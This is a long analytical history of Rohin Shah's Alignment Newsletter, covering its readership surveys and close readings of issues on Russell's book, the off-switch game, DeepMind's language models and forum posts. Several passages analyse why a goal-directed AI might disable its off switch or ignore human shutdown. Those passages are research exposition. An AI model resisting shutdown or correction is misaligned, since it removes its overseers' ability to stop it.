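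Shah hoped that Xiaohu Zhu's Mandarin translation would help the newsletter spread to AI researchers in China. Most of them had probably never seen the forums, so they would have been a new audience. Vael Gates compiled a list of AI safety resources to send to AI researchers and mentioned the translation in it. There seem to be no figures for how many people read the translation. An EA Forum user noticed that the translations all led to the English website, and Zhu replied that he had now got them to "sync". For some time before that, Chinese readers who followed the links may have found only English.

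Slightly more information is available about the copies on LessWrong. Shah's index of the series gives each issue's karma, a score based on readers' votes. About four in five issues scored between 10 and 30, and the highest score was 70, for the issue LessWrong had featured. Votes from established users count for more, so a score of 20 can come from fewer than 20 people, and most readers don't vote. Nearly half of the 173 issues have no comments, but later issues were more likely to get some. About two thirds of the first 52 issues drew none, compared with about 40 percent of the rest. Issue 80, on whether AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people who worry about the long term, drew by far the most comments, with 95.

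### Filan's survey of 2022

The best comparison of the newsletter with other ways of following the field comes from a survey that Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), ran in June and July 2022. It covered 24 alignment resources, including books, courses, podcasts, research agendas and talks. Filan mainly wanted to know how useful AXRP was, so he asked many other people to promote the survey and tried not to make it obvious that he was running it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, helped him design and publicize it.

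Respondents selected the resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated the usefulness of each from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). They also said how likely they would be to recommend each one to a friend entering the field and to a paid alignment researcher. Filan got usable ratings from 99 people. For each resource, he calculated an average rating and a "total usefulness", which was the average multiplied by the number of people who had rated it.

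He published only the top scores for each group and a ceiling for the rest. But since a total is an average times a number of people, it is possible to work out roughly how many people rated the newsletter:

| Group (groups overlap) | Total usefulness | Average usefulness | Raters, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 117 ± 7 | 2.5 or below | at least 46 |
| People trying to enter the field | 76 ± 6 | below 2.7 | at least 28 |
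| People who spend time on technical alignment problems | 42 ± 5 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | about 16 |
| People paid to do technical alignment research | 19 or below | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 4 to 6 |

The newsletter had the fifth-highest total among all respondents, behind the *80,000 Hours* podcast (167), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (166), talks by alignment researchers, and Miles's videos. Among people trying to enter the field, it came second to the podcast. Much of this came from its reach, since close to half of respondents or more had spent over half an hour on it. On average, they found it between "moderately" and "very" useful.

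Paid researchers gave it a much higher average, 3.2, second only to the AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers work on research projects. But only four to six researchers rated the newsletter. Its total isn't among the top ones listed for this group, and Filan gave 19 as the ceiling for unlisted totals, which allows at most six ratings at an average of 3.2. Fewer than four whole-number ratings can't produce that average. With so few ratings, a 95 percent interval around the average would run from about 2 to the top of the scale.

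The small number of paid researchers who rated the newsletter is more informative than their average rating. Shah wrote in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field was reading it. At least ten paid researchers must have rated something in Filan's survey, because their ratings of talks added up to 26 and averaged no more than 2.5. So at most about 60 percent of the paid researchers in the survey had spent half an hour on the newsletter. Shah may well have been right in 2019, since the field grew a great deal over the next three years and the newsletter hardly appeared in the months before the survey. But by 2022 a good many professionals were apparently working without it.

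The survey probably also overstates the newsletter's reach. Shah advertised it as the first news item in issue 172, in early July 2022, listing its author as "Anonymous". Anyone who came from there was already a newsletter reader, and anyone still opening the email after a gap of more than five months probably liked it. Filan let respondents write in where they had heard about the survey but did not report their answers, so the size of this effect is unclear. The advertisement makes the low count among paid researchers more striking, since even with it, no more than six newsletter readers turned up in that group.

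Paid researchers gave the newsletter 3.0 as a recommendation to their peers, on a scale where 3 means a 60 to 80 percent chance of recommending it. That tied it for third place with the *ML Safety Newsletter*, behind conversations with researchers and AXRP. It wasn't among their top recommendations for newcomers, where the cutoff was 2.8, or among newcomers' top recommendations to one another. With four to six raters, the gap between 3.0 and 2.8 isn't meaningful by itself, but it is consistent with Shah's view that the newsletter was for people who already knew the basic arguments. A machine learning academic new to alignment was in the same position as any other newcomer.

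### Shah's own surveys

Shah surveyed his readers in 2019 and again in 2021. In 2019 he wanted responses from anyone who had read at least one issue in the previous two months, and he most wanted to know what value they got from the newsletter. He doesn't seem to have published the 2019 results. When he advertised for contributors that August, he pointed applicants to the retrospective for evidence of the newsletter's impact and didn't mention the survey. In 2021 he wrote that he was as uncertain about its impact as before.

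He did publish results in 2021. There were 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate, from a list of 2,443. Judging by the names people gave, he thought researchers in the field were a good deal more likely to have answered than typical readers. The five possible ratings ran from "Useless" to "This is amazing!", with "Keep doing this" in fourth place, and Shah converted them to numbers from 1 to 5. The newsletter as a whole got 4.47. Its parts all scored lower:

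- regular summaries: 4.27
- highlights: 4.02
- opinions: 3.95
- as a source of interesting things to read: 3.91
- long summaries that took up a whole issue: 3.88

Shah suggested that people subscribe if they value one or two parts, and that different people value different ones. The low score for long summaries surprised him, because readers had told him without prompting that they especially liked those. He said he would probably write fewer. One reader quickly objected, saying that Shah should trust a survey of 66 people over one fan, but that this fan would be sad to see them go. Shah replied that he would still write them for big topics.

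The high ratings are unsurprising because the 66 respondents were volunteers, and people who find a newsletter useless rarely fill in its survey. Their written answers are more informative. By far the most common was that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, "especially for articles that are not on the Alignment Forum". These respondents evidently had another way to follow the Forum and relied on Shah for the rest, which included most of the academic work. This is the clearest direct evidence that the newsletter brought academic research to forum readers. No similar group of academics in the published results said they relied on it for forum posts.

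### What readers wrote

Readers also described their habits in comments on the 2019 retrospective. One active commenter valued being kept up to date on all the research in the field and did not know how else to find new papers and posts. Another, on the EA Forum, said the newsletter helped maintain their "situational awareness" of the field. Both wrote as people who already followed alignment closely.

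Several others were laypeople. One, who helped build infrastructure for technical researchers, read the newsletter occasionally to follow overall trends and would have liked a quarterly or yearly summary of the most important papers. Another read it on LessWrong without subscribing. This reader did not understand most of it in detail but wanted to follow the field closely enough to catch up later from the archives. A third, also a self-described relative layperson, did not understand the papers deeply but found the differences between the papers and Shah's opinions very useful for keeping the "shape of the field" in mind.

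The most detailed account came from a second-year college student who hoped to work in computing ethics. Shah had been puzzled that anyone outside the field read the newsletter, and had offered four guesses: it was easier to understand than he thought, people used it only to find papers and skipped his summaries, they felt they understood it when they didn't, or they enjoyed feeling part of an elite that could follow the jargon. He found only the first plausible. The student laughed at the last and admitted, "that might be me at this point!", but also looked up whatever they didn't understand in a summary, and had started to learn some of the field that way.

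An outsider could have learned forum ideas from the newsletter this way, but it took some determination. The student wasn't a complete outsider, having already been to AI safety meetings at their university. All of these readers commented on LessWrong or the EA Forum, so they are a poor guide to people who read the newsletter only by email. One of them suspected that serious readers subscribed and casual readers found it on LessWrong. Shah answered that many subscribers skimmed it too, and that skimmers probably far outnumbered thorough readers everywhere.

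### Readers outside the alignment community

The only evidence about academic readers with no connection to alignment comes from Shah's sample and from people he met. He had met some researchers working on AI ethics, fairness, bias or explanations who had expressed interest in the newsletter. He occasionally covered those topics, and he thought people who cared about the short-term effects of AI were more likely than others to care about the long-term ones. He didn't say how many of these researchers he had met or whether they went on to read the forum work.

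If researchers with no visible interest in existential risk still made up 24 percent of the list in 2021, there were nearly 600 of them, and about 230 would have opened each issue at the average open rate. That would be a substantial audience for ideas from the forums. The estimate is probably too high, since people open fewer emails about subjects that interest them less, and the sample was two years old by then. At the low end of the interval, 11 percent, the same open rate would still give about 100 such readers per issue.

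Shah was fairly confident that the newsletter had been good for AI safety's reputation and his own. By August 2019, he said, it had made him "well known in some communities". When he added up the newsletter's benefits, he counted none for subscribers who worked on neither long-term safety nor AI strategy and policy, because he knew so little about what they got from it.

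## Academic work explained to forum readers: three issues read closely

Subscribers who relied on Shah for research from outside the Alignment Forum mostly read it in his words, since only about a hundred people followed a link from a typical issue. It therefore matters how closely his summaries matched the originals. Three issues are useful for checking this because the main item in each is a long summary of work from outside the forums. Issue 69 (2019) covers a book by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind CHAI, where Shah was then a student. Issue 162 (2021) covers a Stanford report on large AI models, and issue 173 (July 2022) covers language models built by DeepMind. Shah gave these works far more space than he gave most papers, so these issues show his summaries at their most thorough.

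### Russell's book and assistance games

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that AI researchers have been working with the wrong model of a good machine. They give a machine a fixed objective and call it intelligent if it achieves that objective. When the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more harm. A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Russell wants machines that pursue people's objectives instead. Such a machine would start out uncertain about what people want and learn from their behavior.

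Russell wrote the book for readers outside the forums. According to Shah's summary of Russell's interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, the intended audiences were laypeople, AI researchers, and academics in other fields who could help work out how behavior reveals preferences. Shah told subscribers that he had "substantially reorganized" the book for people who already knew about AI safety, and he skipped many arguments and counterarguments that Russell had included for newcomers.

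Shah's version is close to the book where the two can be compared. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* reproduces a passage in which Russell warns that machines of the usual kind will pursue their objective even if it is wrong, resist attempts to switch them off, and acquire any resources that help. Shah explained the first two dangers at some length but covered the third only by mentioning "convergent instrumental subgoals", meaning intermediate aims that are useful for almost any final goal. Forum readers knew the phrase, though most of Russell's lay readers would not have. In another quoted passage, Russell says people often ask him why AI researchers would change course when the old approach has so much momentum. Shah reported his answer, that companies have a strong financial reason to build machines that learn preferences, and added as his own example that he would pay a lot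 for an assistant that knew when he liked to have meetings.

After the book, Shah summarized several of the papers behind it. The most basic is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, which turns Russell's proposal into a mathematical problem now called an assistance game. A human and a robot play together and get the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises those probabilities as it watches the human. The reward is for satisfying the human's wants, so if the human wants coffee, both players score when the human drinks it, and the robot gets nothing for drinking coffee itself.

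Shah explained how an assistance game differs from earlier work, in which a robot watched a person who behaved as if the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, the human can do better by teaching, for instance by choosing actions that make a preference obvious. The robot learns while it acts, so it has to weigh finding out more against doing the task. A reader could understand the idea from Shah's summary without opening the paper.

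### The off switch, with numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering one action and has three choices. It can act immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as a chance move that determines what the action is worth. The human knows the result, while the robot knows only the odds.

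Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, a human who knows the action's value will allow it when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −20, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the highest of the three.

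The general result has the same form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the robot's incentive to wait as the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative. With a perfectly rational human, this equals the smaller of the good that waiting preserves compared with switching off (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the harm it avoids compared with acting (here 0.4 × 20 = 8). Neither amount can be negative, so a robot with a rational human never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is the familiar principle that free information can't make a decision worse, applied to the human's choice.

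The advantage shrinks if the robot is more confident or the human less reliable. The table gives the expected value of each choice for the same two possible outcomes:

| Probability of +10 | Act | Switch off | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

At 0.6, the robot should wait unless the human errs more than about 43 percent of the time. If the human decided by coin toss, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot should switch itself off. At 0.95, an error rate of 10 percent makes acting the better choice. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses by waiting for anyone else.

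Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, but the tradeoff is the same. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can determine fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

Shah's summary omits the toddler example and the numbers but contains the whole argument. He described the three choices, explained that a rational human guarantees the better of the action's value and zero, and covered the cases in which the robot is certain, fairly confident or very unsure. He also reported the drawback that a robot that is very uncertain about what people want can't help them much. He left out one finding that alignment researchers had reason to care about. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot more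 actions to choose from, maintaining the same incentive to wait made the robot lose more of its usefulness. They concluded that human oversight would probably be harder to preserve as an AI system's decisions became more complex.

In his opinion on the paper, Shah raised what he called a nitpick. The game ends as soon as the human decides, but a real robot that stays on can keep learning. It might disable the switch, do nothing for a while, watch the human to find out why they wanted it off, and then act well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had made much the same point in their conclusion, calling it an important limitation of the model, but people who read only the newsletter could easily have thought the paper had missed it. Shah went further, arguing that a robot doing nothing until it knew how to be useful would hardly be a catastrophe, and that the really bad outcomes came from a robot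 that was confident about the wrong goal.

### The objections Shah put beside it

Two critics had focused on that danger, and Shah summarized their work right after the off-switch paper. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey showed that a robot with a mistaken belief about the reward may ignore the switch. A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 will take it even if the true value is −20 and the human wants it to stop. Carey argued that an off switch is for when every other safety measure has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot's beliefs being right.

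Yudkowsky's objection, in *Problem of fully updated deference*, applies even to a robot that starts out suitably uncertain. As the robot learns, its uncertainty falls. Once it has learned all it can, it maximizes the average over the remaining possibilities. This is no different from maximizing a known objective, so the robot has the usual reasons to disable the switch. In the table, the robot's incentive to wait for a perfect human falls from 6 to 1 as it moves from 0.6 to 0.95.

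Shah thought that both objections mattered only if the robot's beliefs were wrong. If its beliefs were right, by the time it had nothing left to learn it would know that people don't like to be killed and do like to be happy, and it could safely act on that knowledge. The question was therefore whether designers could give a robot reasonable starting beliefs. He relayed Russell's answer that the robot should never rule out any possibility completely. It could start with simple guesses about what people want and consider more possibilities when those guesses explained behavior badly. Shah thought this could work in principle, but he wasn't sure it was computationally feasible or could deal with preferences that change over time.

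This part of the issue is the most useful for exchange between the two communities, because a forum reader who knew Yudkowsky's objection could see exactly which assumption of the Berkeley theory it challenged and how Russell would respond. Shah was not neutral, since he was a student at Russell's center, but he said that he agreed with much of the book and would use his opinion section for the disagreements.

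Shah's main disagreement with Russell was about how people would build powerful AI. Russell expected it to need conceptual breakthroughs, for example in understanding language and in planning at several levels of detail. Shah thought it might come from learning alone. In that case designers would also face the problem of inner alignment, which the book hardly covers. Here Shah did recast Russell's work in the forums' terms, but openly and in the opinion section. The language models in issue 173 were closer to Shah's scenario than to Russell's, since their developers improved them mainly by training larger networks on more text.

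Shah also described *Inverse Reward Design*, in which Hadfield-Menell and others applied Russell's third principle, that behavior is the main evidence about preferences, to the people who write reward functions. The paper treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environments where the designer tested it. If a robot has trained only on dirt and grass, the reward function contains no information about lava, and a cautious robot will avoid it. Shah pointed out that the caution is a separate assumption, which would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar pots of gold. He thought the paper had probably influenced his own work on learning preferences from the state of the world.

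### How forum readers took the book

According to Shah's index, Issue 69 scored 60 points on LessWrong, the second-highest score of any issue, and got 12 comments. MIRI, whose researchers published much of their work on the forums, praised Shah's review in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) for placing Russell's views within the wider AI safety field. Readers seem to have needed that context, since one person on the Alignment Forum wondered why Russell didn't engage more with the technical safety community. Somebody answered that he had been busy with academics, policymakers and the book.

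Some of the people who commented on the issue had read the book. One quoted the only paragraph in which Russell discusses controlling a powerful machine whose workings nobody understands. Russell writes there that if this were the task, "we would be toast", and the commenter thought it unfortunate that he wrote nothing more about it. Another had never understood what CHAI meant by "provably beneficial" AI, and quoted several passages on what a proof about a real machine could establish. In them, Russell also warns that such proofs usually treat the machine as separate from its environment, when real machines are part of theirs, and the commenter pointed to the forum's work on embedded agency. These readers added the forums' own concerns to the summary without much help from Shah.

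A third commenter, who rarely had anything to say about the newsletter, found this issue especially helpful. They had been deciding whether to read the book and were now more likely to, because they disagreed with so much of what Shah had reported. This is good evidence that a forum reader moved from the summary to the original, though the commenter had expressed only an intention to read it.

One reader challenged Shah's reply to Carey and Yudkowsky, arguing that a machine might predict events as well as people do without dividing the world into things like "human" and "killed", in which case it could not simply know that humans don't like to be killed. Shah said he would count this as an incorrect belief about the reward. The reader was reluctant to call a belief incorrect if it made all the right predictions, because doing so might lead people to expect that more data would correct it.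 This was a substantive objection to a theory from academic papers, but the reader posted it where the researchers behind them had no particular reason to look.

In the same comments, Shah explained his disagreement with Russell more fully. He imagined a machine made of explicit algorithms for planning and causal reasoning, with neural networks supplying only inputs such as vision. Designers could inspect each part of such a machine, and the inner alignment problem would not arise. He had left this out of the email because his thoughts were confused and he didn't want to misrepresent anyone's beliefs "in a publication read by a thousand people".

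Shah also said that he had almost included a critical review of *Human Compatible* to show the other side, but left it out because he couldn't understand it. His best guess was that the reviewer thought superintelligence would never exist. If that was the review's whole argument, he didn't want to include it, because people in the field had heard the claim more than enough. One reader agreed with his choice. Leaving the review out was a reasonable way to save subscribers' time, but it left them with Russell's argument and objections from people who already took AI risk seriously, and nothing from a critic who did not.

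### What Shah selected from the Stanford report

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, draws attention to a change in how people build AI. Developers used to train a separate model for each task, but they now increasingly train one very large model on a broad range of data and adapt it to many tasks. The paper calls these "foundation models" because other systems depend on them and because they are unfinished when training ends. It emphasizes that their abilities emerge from large-scale training without anyone designing them, which makes those abilities hard to predict, and that many products depend on the same few models and inherit their defects.

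Shah explained foundation models as the latest step in a longer history. Machine learning had replaced many hand-written algorithms with a few that learned how to compute answers. Deep learning then did the same for hand-made features, the properties of the data that programmers used to specify in advance. Foundation models were now replacing many trained models with a few large ones. He also reported the argument that universities are the best place to study the risks, because they have experts in many fields and because companies don't always profit from what benefits society. His explanation was accurate, and people with no background in alignment could have followed it.

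After that, Shah stopped trying to represent the whole report. It was more than 150 pages long, and he told readers that much of it wasn't very relevant to alignment. He listed points that had interested him instead, with page or section numbers:

- Language models may use a grammatical construction correctly once and fail to use it again, especially on unfamiliar material.
- Robotics researchers want many of the same things as alignment researchers, such as a clear way to specify a task, and systems that are safe and robust.
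- Models that generate sequences well could guide a search for mathematical proofs, and what they learn in one field could help in another with less data.
- Anyone forecasting the effects of AI over the next five to ten years should read the chapter on applications, where nearly every use requires reliability.
- The usual way to evaluate a foundation model is by its performance on later tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether better data, training or adaptation deserves the credit.

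Shah wrote no separate opinion on the report, so his judgments appear in the summary. This departed from his rule that a summary should contain only what the authors would agree with, though he made it clear which remarks were his. His additions mostly guided alignment readers to the parts they could use. The Stanford abstract gives equal weight to technical matters, to applications in law, healthcare and education, and to effects such as inequity and environmental damage. Subscribers learned very little about these effects. Shah's summary of the introduction conveyed the report's picture of AI as a problem for many disciplines, but the points he selected after that reflected a technical researcher's interests.

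Shah also mentioned the report's section on AI safety and alignment but suspected it held little new for his readers. In this case the academics had already read about alignment, and the forum readers had less to learn from them about it than about any other subject.

Two forum posts in the same issue show why the change mattered to alignment researchers. Daniel Ziegler listed what a "sandwiching" experiment needs. In such an experiment, researchers try to get good answers from a model that can outperform the people supervising it. For example, the model reads a whole scientific paper while the supervisors see only the abstract, and the researchers then check its answers against those of people who have read the whole paper. Evan Hubinger proposed an "auditing game", in which one side hides a flaw in a model and the other has to find it. He hoped eventually to train a large language model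 to find the flaws. Ziegler and Hubinger both treated large models as something to experiment on now. Shah didn't connect their posts to the Stanford report. On LessWrong, issue 162 scored 25 points and got no comments.

### What DeepMind's models could do

Issue 173, which turned out to be the last, led with two papers about language models from DeepMind, where Shah now worked. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller ones, the smallest with 44 million. They tested the models on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best published result from other language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that had one.

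Gopher averaged 60.0 percent on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 43.9 for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8 for human experts. It scored 71.6 percent on reading tests for high school students, compared with 47.9 for the best earlier language model and 69.4 for paid online workers. Rae and colleagues had trained all six models on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which let them isolate the effect of size. Gopher beat the best of the smaller models by more than a quarter on 79 of the 152 tasks and by less on 57, and did no better on 16. The gains were largest in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as medicine. They were small in mathematics and logical reasoning, where Rae and colleagues thought size alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough.

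Later models have surpassed Gopher in all of these areas, and mathematics has become one of AI's strongest subjects. Much of that progress came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and from letting models reason at length before answering.

Shah reported the 100 wins out of 124 but none of the exam or reading scores. He found the comparison between models trained on the same amount of text most interesting, and he listed the subjects that gained most and least. He also explained that larger models tended to answer toxic user messages in kind, but that a prompt telling Gopher to be respectful, polite and inclusive removed this trend. Human raters saw no advantage in training the model further on 5 billion tokens of dialogue over using the prompt.

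This was a good explanation of the experiments, and it contains no forum vocabulary. Surprisingly, it also has no link to long-term risk, although Shah could have found one in the paper. Rae and colleagues discussed how language models might help with AI safety research, and Geoffrey Irving, the last author listed, was active in both communities. They also compared Gopher with predictions by 73 forecasters, who had expected scores on the 57-subject exam to reach 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. If progress were even between those dates, scores would have reached 60 percent around the end of 2022, about a year after Gopher did. Shah left out this comparison, although forum readers cared a great deal about the pace of AI progress.

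At least one reader took the summary as a substitute for the paper. The day after the issue appeared on LessWrong, New Savanna's *Effects of scaling model parameters, but not number of tokens* (2022) reposted Shah's text. The blogger's title repeats the point Shah found most interesting, which suggests that the blogger adopted his emphasis. Other forum readers discussed the model without the newsletter. In *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3*, LessWrong users worked directly from DeepMind's publications, apparently when the model was new. Shah's summary came seven months after the paper.

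They discussed a companion paper, which Shah also covered further down the issue. It described a model that searched a database of existing text while it wrote, so that it had less need to memorize. With 7 billion parameters, one fortieth as many as Gopher, the model often matched or beat Gopher at predicting text. The issue's other papers were about social harms from language models and about agents that learn by following an expert. Shah listed the six types of harm, from discrimination to environmental damage, told readers that the paper on harms didn't cover alignment risks, and sent them to a different paper. He also explained which parts of the training the agents needed to remember a route after the expert had left, and praised the experiments without claiming that they mattered for alignment.

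### From training budgets to forecasts

In the other leading paper in issue 173, Jordan Hoffmann and others studied whether a fixed amount of computing power is better used to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. For each amount of computing power, they trained many models and plotted each model's error in predicting text against its size. The lowest point of the curve gave the best size for that amount. They then looked at how the best size changed as computing power increased.

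Shah went through the mathematics. The computing power used in training is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. If the best number of parameters grows as the computing budget to the power *a*, and the best amount of text as the budget to the power *b*, then *a* + *b* = 1. Earlier research had estimated *a* at 0.74, which meant that a developer with ten times the budget should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. The new estimates were between 0.46 and 0.5. At 0.5, a tenfold budget should increase both 3.2 times. By this standard, existing models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, DeepMind used the same computing power as for Gopher to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including the 57-subject exam, where it scored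 67.5 percent.

Shah told readers who didn't want the details that they could skip to his opinion, where he discussed what the result meant for when transformative AI would arrive, a question the paper wasn't about. He thought someone extrapolating from recent progress should expect it sooner, because developers could now get better models for the same money. But some forum readers used a method called biological anchors, which estimates the cost of training a model of the size that might match a human brain. If a model of that size needs more text than people had thought, it costs more to train, and the forecast moves later. Shah wasn't sure whether the result should also change the estimate of the size required.

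A commenter in another forum thread had estimated the size of this effect. The forecast had assumed that the text required grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but the new result implied that it grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters. For a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, this multiplies the computing power needed by 100,000 to the power 0.2, or ten, which would delay the forecast by a few years. Someone else replied that the result should probably shorten timelines overall.

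The comments under issue 173 moved from a finding about how to budget for training to an argument about human evolution. One reader thought that Chinchilla implied human brains were undertrained too, at least on text, so an AI system with far fewer parameters than a brain might match a person. Shah replied that brains might just learn more efficiently than neural networks. But he added that the reader could still be right, because it might be easier for evolution to double the size of a brain than the length of a childhood. A child who takes twice as long to grow up is more likely to die before having children. Readers still had the original finding to refer to, so they could tell Shah's explanation from the speculation.

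The same reader caught a more serious mistake. Shah had written that existing models were "overtrained", but the paper found the opposite. Another commenter defended the word, arguing that a model with too many parameters for its text has had too much training per piece of text. Shah said he had just meant "undertrained" and corrected the post. Subscribers who had already read the email probably never saw the correction.

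## Forum work explained to academics: three issues read closely

Forum posts were harder to explain to academics than the Gopher paper was to explain to forum readers. Shah tried to write clearly for people in traditional AI, but he wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that he would have guessed the newsletter was still hard for outsiders to understand.

Issues 94, 127 and 171 are a good test of how well the newsletter explained forum work to academics because each opened with such work: a short argument, a mathematical theory and a debate. Some subscribers were researchers with no visible interest in existential risk, but none of them seems to have left a reaction. Shah's index shows one LessWrong comment across the three issues. Any judgment of whether a machine learning researcher could have followed them must therefore rest on the text.

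### Translating between human and machine concepts

Issue 94, from April 2020, began with *Alignment as Translation*, a post by John Wentworth. Computing power and information keep getting cheaper, and Wentworth asked what would happen if both were free. Software could then model the physical world perfectly, down to the molecules. People would still need a way to specify what they want, such as healthy trees, but the model could predict the future without the concept of a tree. Wentworth considered translating between human concepts and the model's to be the central problem of alignment.

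He went through five ways to do it and compared each to translating English into Korean:

- Programmers can translate by hand, as they do now, which is slow and error-prone.
- They can use better tools, like a translator with a dictionary. But somebody would first have to define "tree" in terms of low-level measurements, and anyone who could do that could probably automate the whole job.
- They can give the machine examples, as in much of machine learning. This is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know that they are supposed to be learning a language.
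- They can reward good translations, as in reinforcement learning, but then they need a way to recognize a good translation.
- They can have the AI translate. But first they have to get across the request "please learn this language", and if they get that wrong, nothing after it will work.

Wentworth called the last difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem, since the machine can't help with the one translation that would tell it to help.

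Shah restated all this in two paragraphs in the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that as AI systems approach omniscience, the interface becomes the limit on what people can do with them, and that the main difficulty is the gap between the user's concepts and the machine's, which might be very alien. The summary ended with the chicken-and-egg problem. It contains almost no forum vocabulary, and a machine learning researcher could have understood it on a first reading.

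However, that researcher would have missed the part of the post closest to their own work. Shah said that Wentworth had considered "a few ways" to translate and that none solved the problem, but he didn't name any. Two of Wentworth's five ways are learning from examples and learning from rewards, the standard methods of machine learning. A reader of the summary couldn't tell that Wentworth was criticizing these methods, or why.

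Shah had posted a draft of his summary under the original post. Another reader had already asked there why an AI system would think in terms of molecules when it could use concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth answered that higher-level concepts would make translation easier only if they resembled human ones. He said Shah's draft captured the key ideas but pointed him to this answer. Shah then revised the wording, so the summary that academic readers received presented low-level simulation as just one example of an alien way of thinking.

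Shah's opinion was harder to follow than the summary. He liked Wentworth's view but doubted that translation was the central problem. If bad translation were the main source of danger, he would just give the AI system an undo button or an off switch. He thought this wouldn't work because the system is optimizing for something. He left out the step that connects the two, which is that a system with a goal has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Readers who remembered the off-switch papers in issue 69 could fill this in, but a new reader would probably have been puzzled.

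Shah linked to his longer exchange with Wentworth in the comments on *Alignment as Translation*. Wentworth argued that a system could, like a nuclear weapon, be dangerous without optimizing for anything if it could make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shah thought that making AI slow and reversible would eliminate about 95 percent of the problems, and that people could then use that system to design one that eliminated 99 percent, and so on.

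Wentworth, who had tried to automate things in industry, expected most of the value to depend on the rare cases. Solving 95 percent of the problems might produce less than 10 percent of the value. A product that limited might help its makers get to 96 percent, and the next one to 96.5, without ever dealing with the rest. Developers also most need to see the rare failures in testing, but seldom do because those failures are rare. Shah replied that this could happen, and that he had an intuition against it but no good argument.

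Many machine learning researchers know from experience how hard rare cases are, so they could have contributed more to this exchange than to almost anything else in the issue, but they would have had to click the link to find it.

Another forum post in the issue needed less translation because Jesse Clifton had written it in terms of game theory. Two developers with different goals each build a learning agent to act for them. They can agree on a fair joint objective and let each agent punish the other for departing from it. But the agents may still choose strategies from different equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) or start with different beliefs, and either mismatch can be disastrous. Shah related this to one of his own papers, which put the difficulty more simply: the best thing to do depends on who your partner is, and you may be wrong about that.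 The link gave academics a paper in a familiar form to read next.

There is little sign that Wentworth's post had any effect outside the forums. The site lists twelve later posts that link to it, all on LessWrong or the EA Forum, and two of them are issues of the newsletter. But the site seems to track only links from those forums, so a journal article that cited the post would not appear on the list.

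The closest academic parallel is a 2024 paper by Sucholutsky, Kello, Griffiths and others, who work in computer science, psychology and cognitive science. They argue that an AI system and people have to align the concepts they use to understand the world before the system's values can be aligned with people's. This is close to Wentworth's claim, and it appeared almost four years after issue 94. The resemblance isn't good evidence of influence, though, because they present their argument as combining ideas from philosophy, cognitive science and deep learning, and researchers in those fields had been studying concepts long before the forums existed.

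### Cartesian frames

Shah devoted all of issue 127 to Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Researchers who build agents usually take the boundary between an agent and its environment for granted. Garrabrant wanted to treat that boundary as something people draw, and to compare different ways of drawing it. In Shah's example, if a whole sports team is the agent, the environment is the field and the opposing team, but if one player is the agent, the environment also includes that player's teammates.

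A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant used the example of somebody who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the umbrella** | umbrella and rain | umbrella and sun |
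| **Leave the umbrella** | no umbrella and rain | no umbrella and sun |

The agent picks the row, the environment picks the column, and the cell is the world that results. A property of the world, such as "it is raining", is a set of cells. The agent can *ensure* a property if some row lies entirely inside that set, and *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside. The agent *controls* a property if it can do both. In symbols, A is the set of agent options, E is the set of environment options, and *a*·*e* is the world that results from *a* and *e*. The agent can ensure a property S if there is an *a* in A such that *a*·*e* is in S for every *e* in E, and can prevent S if there is an *a* in A such that *a*·*e* is outside S for every *e* in E.

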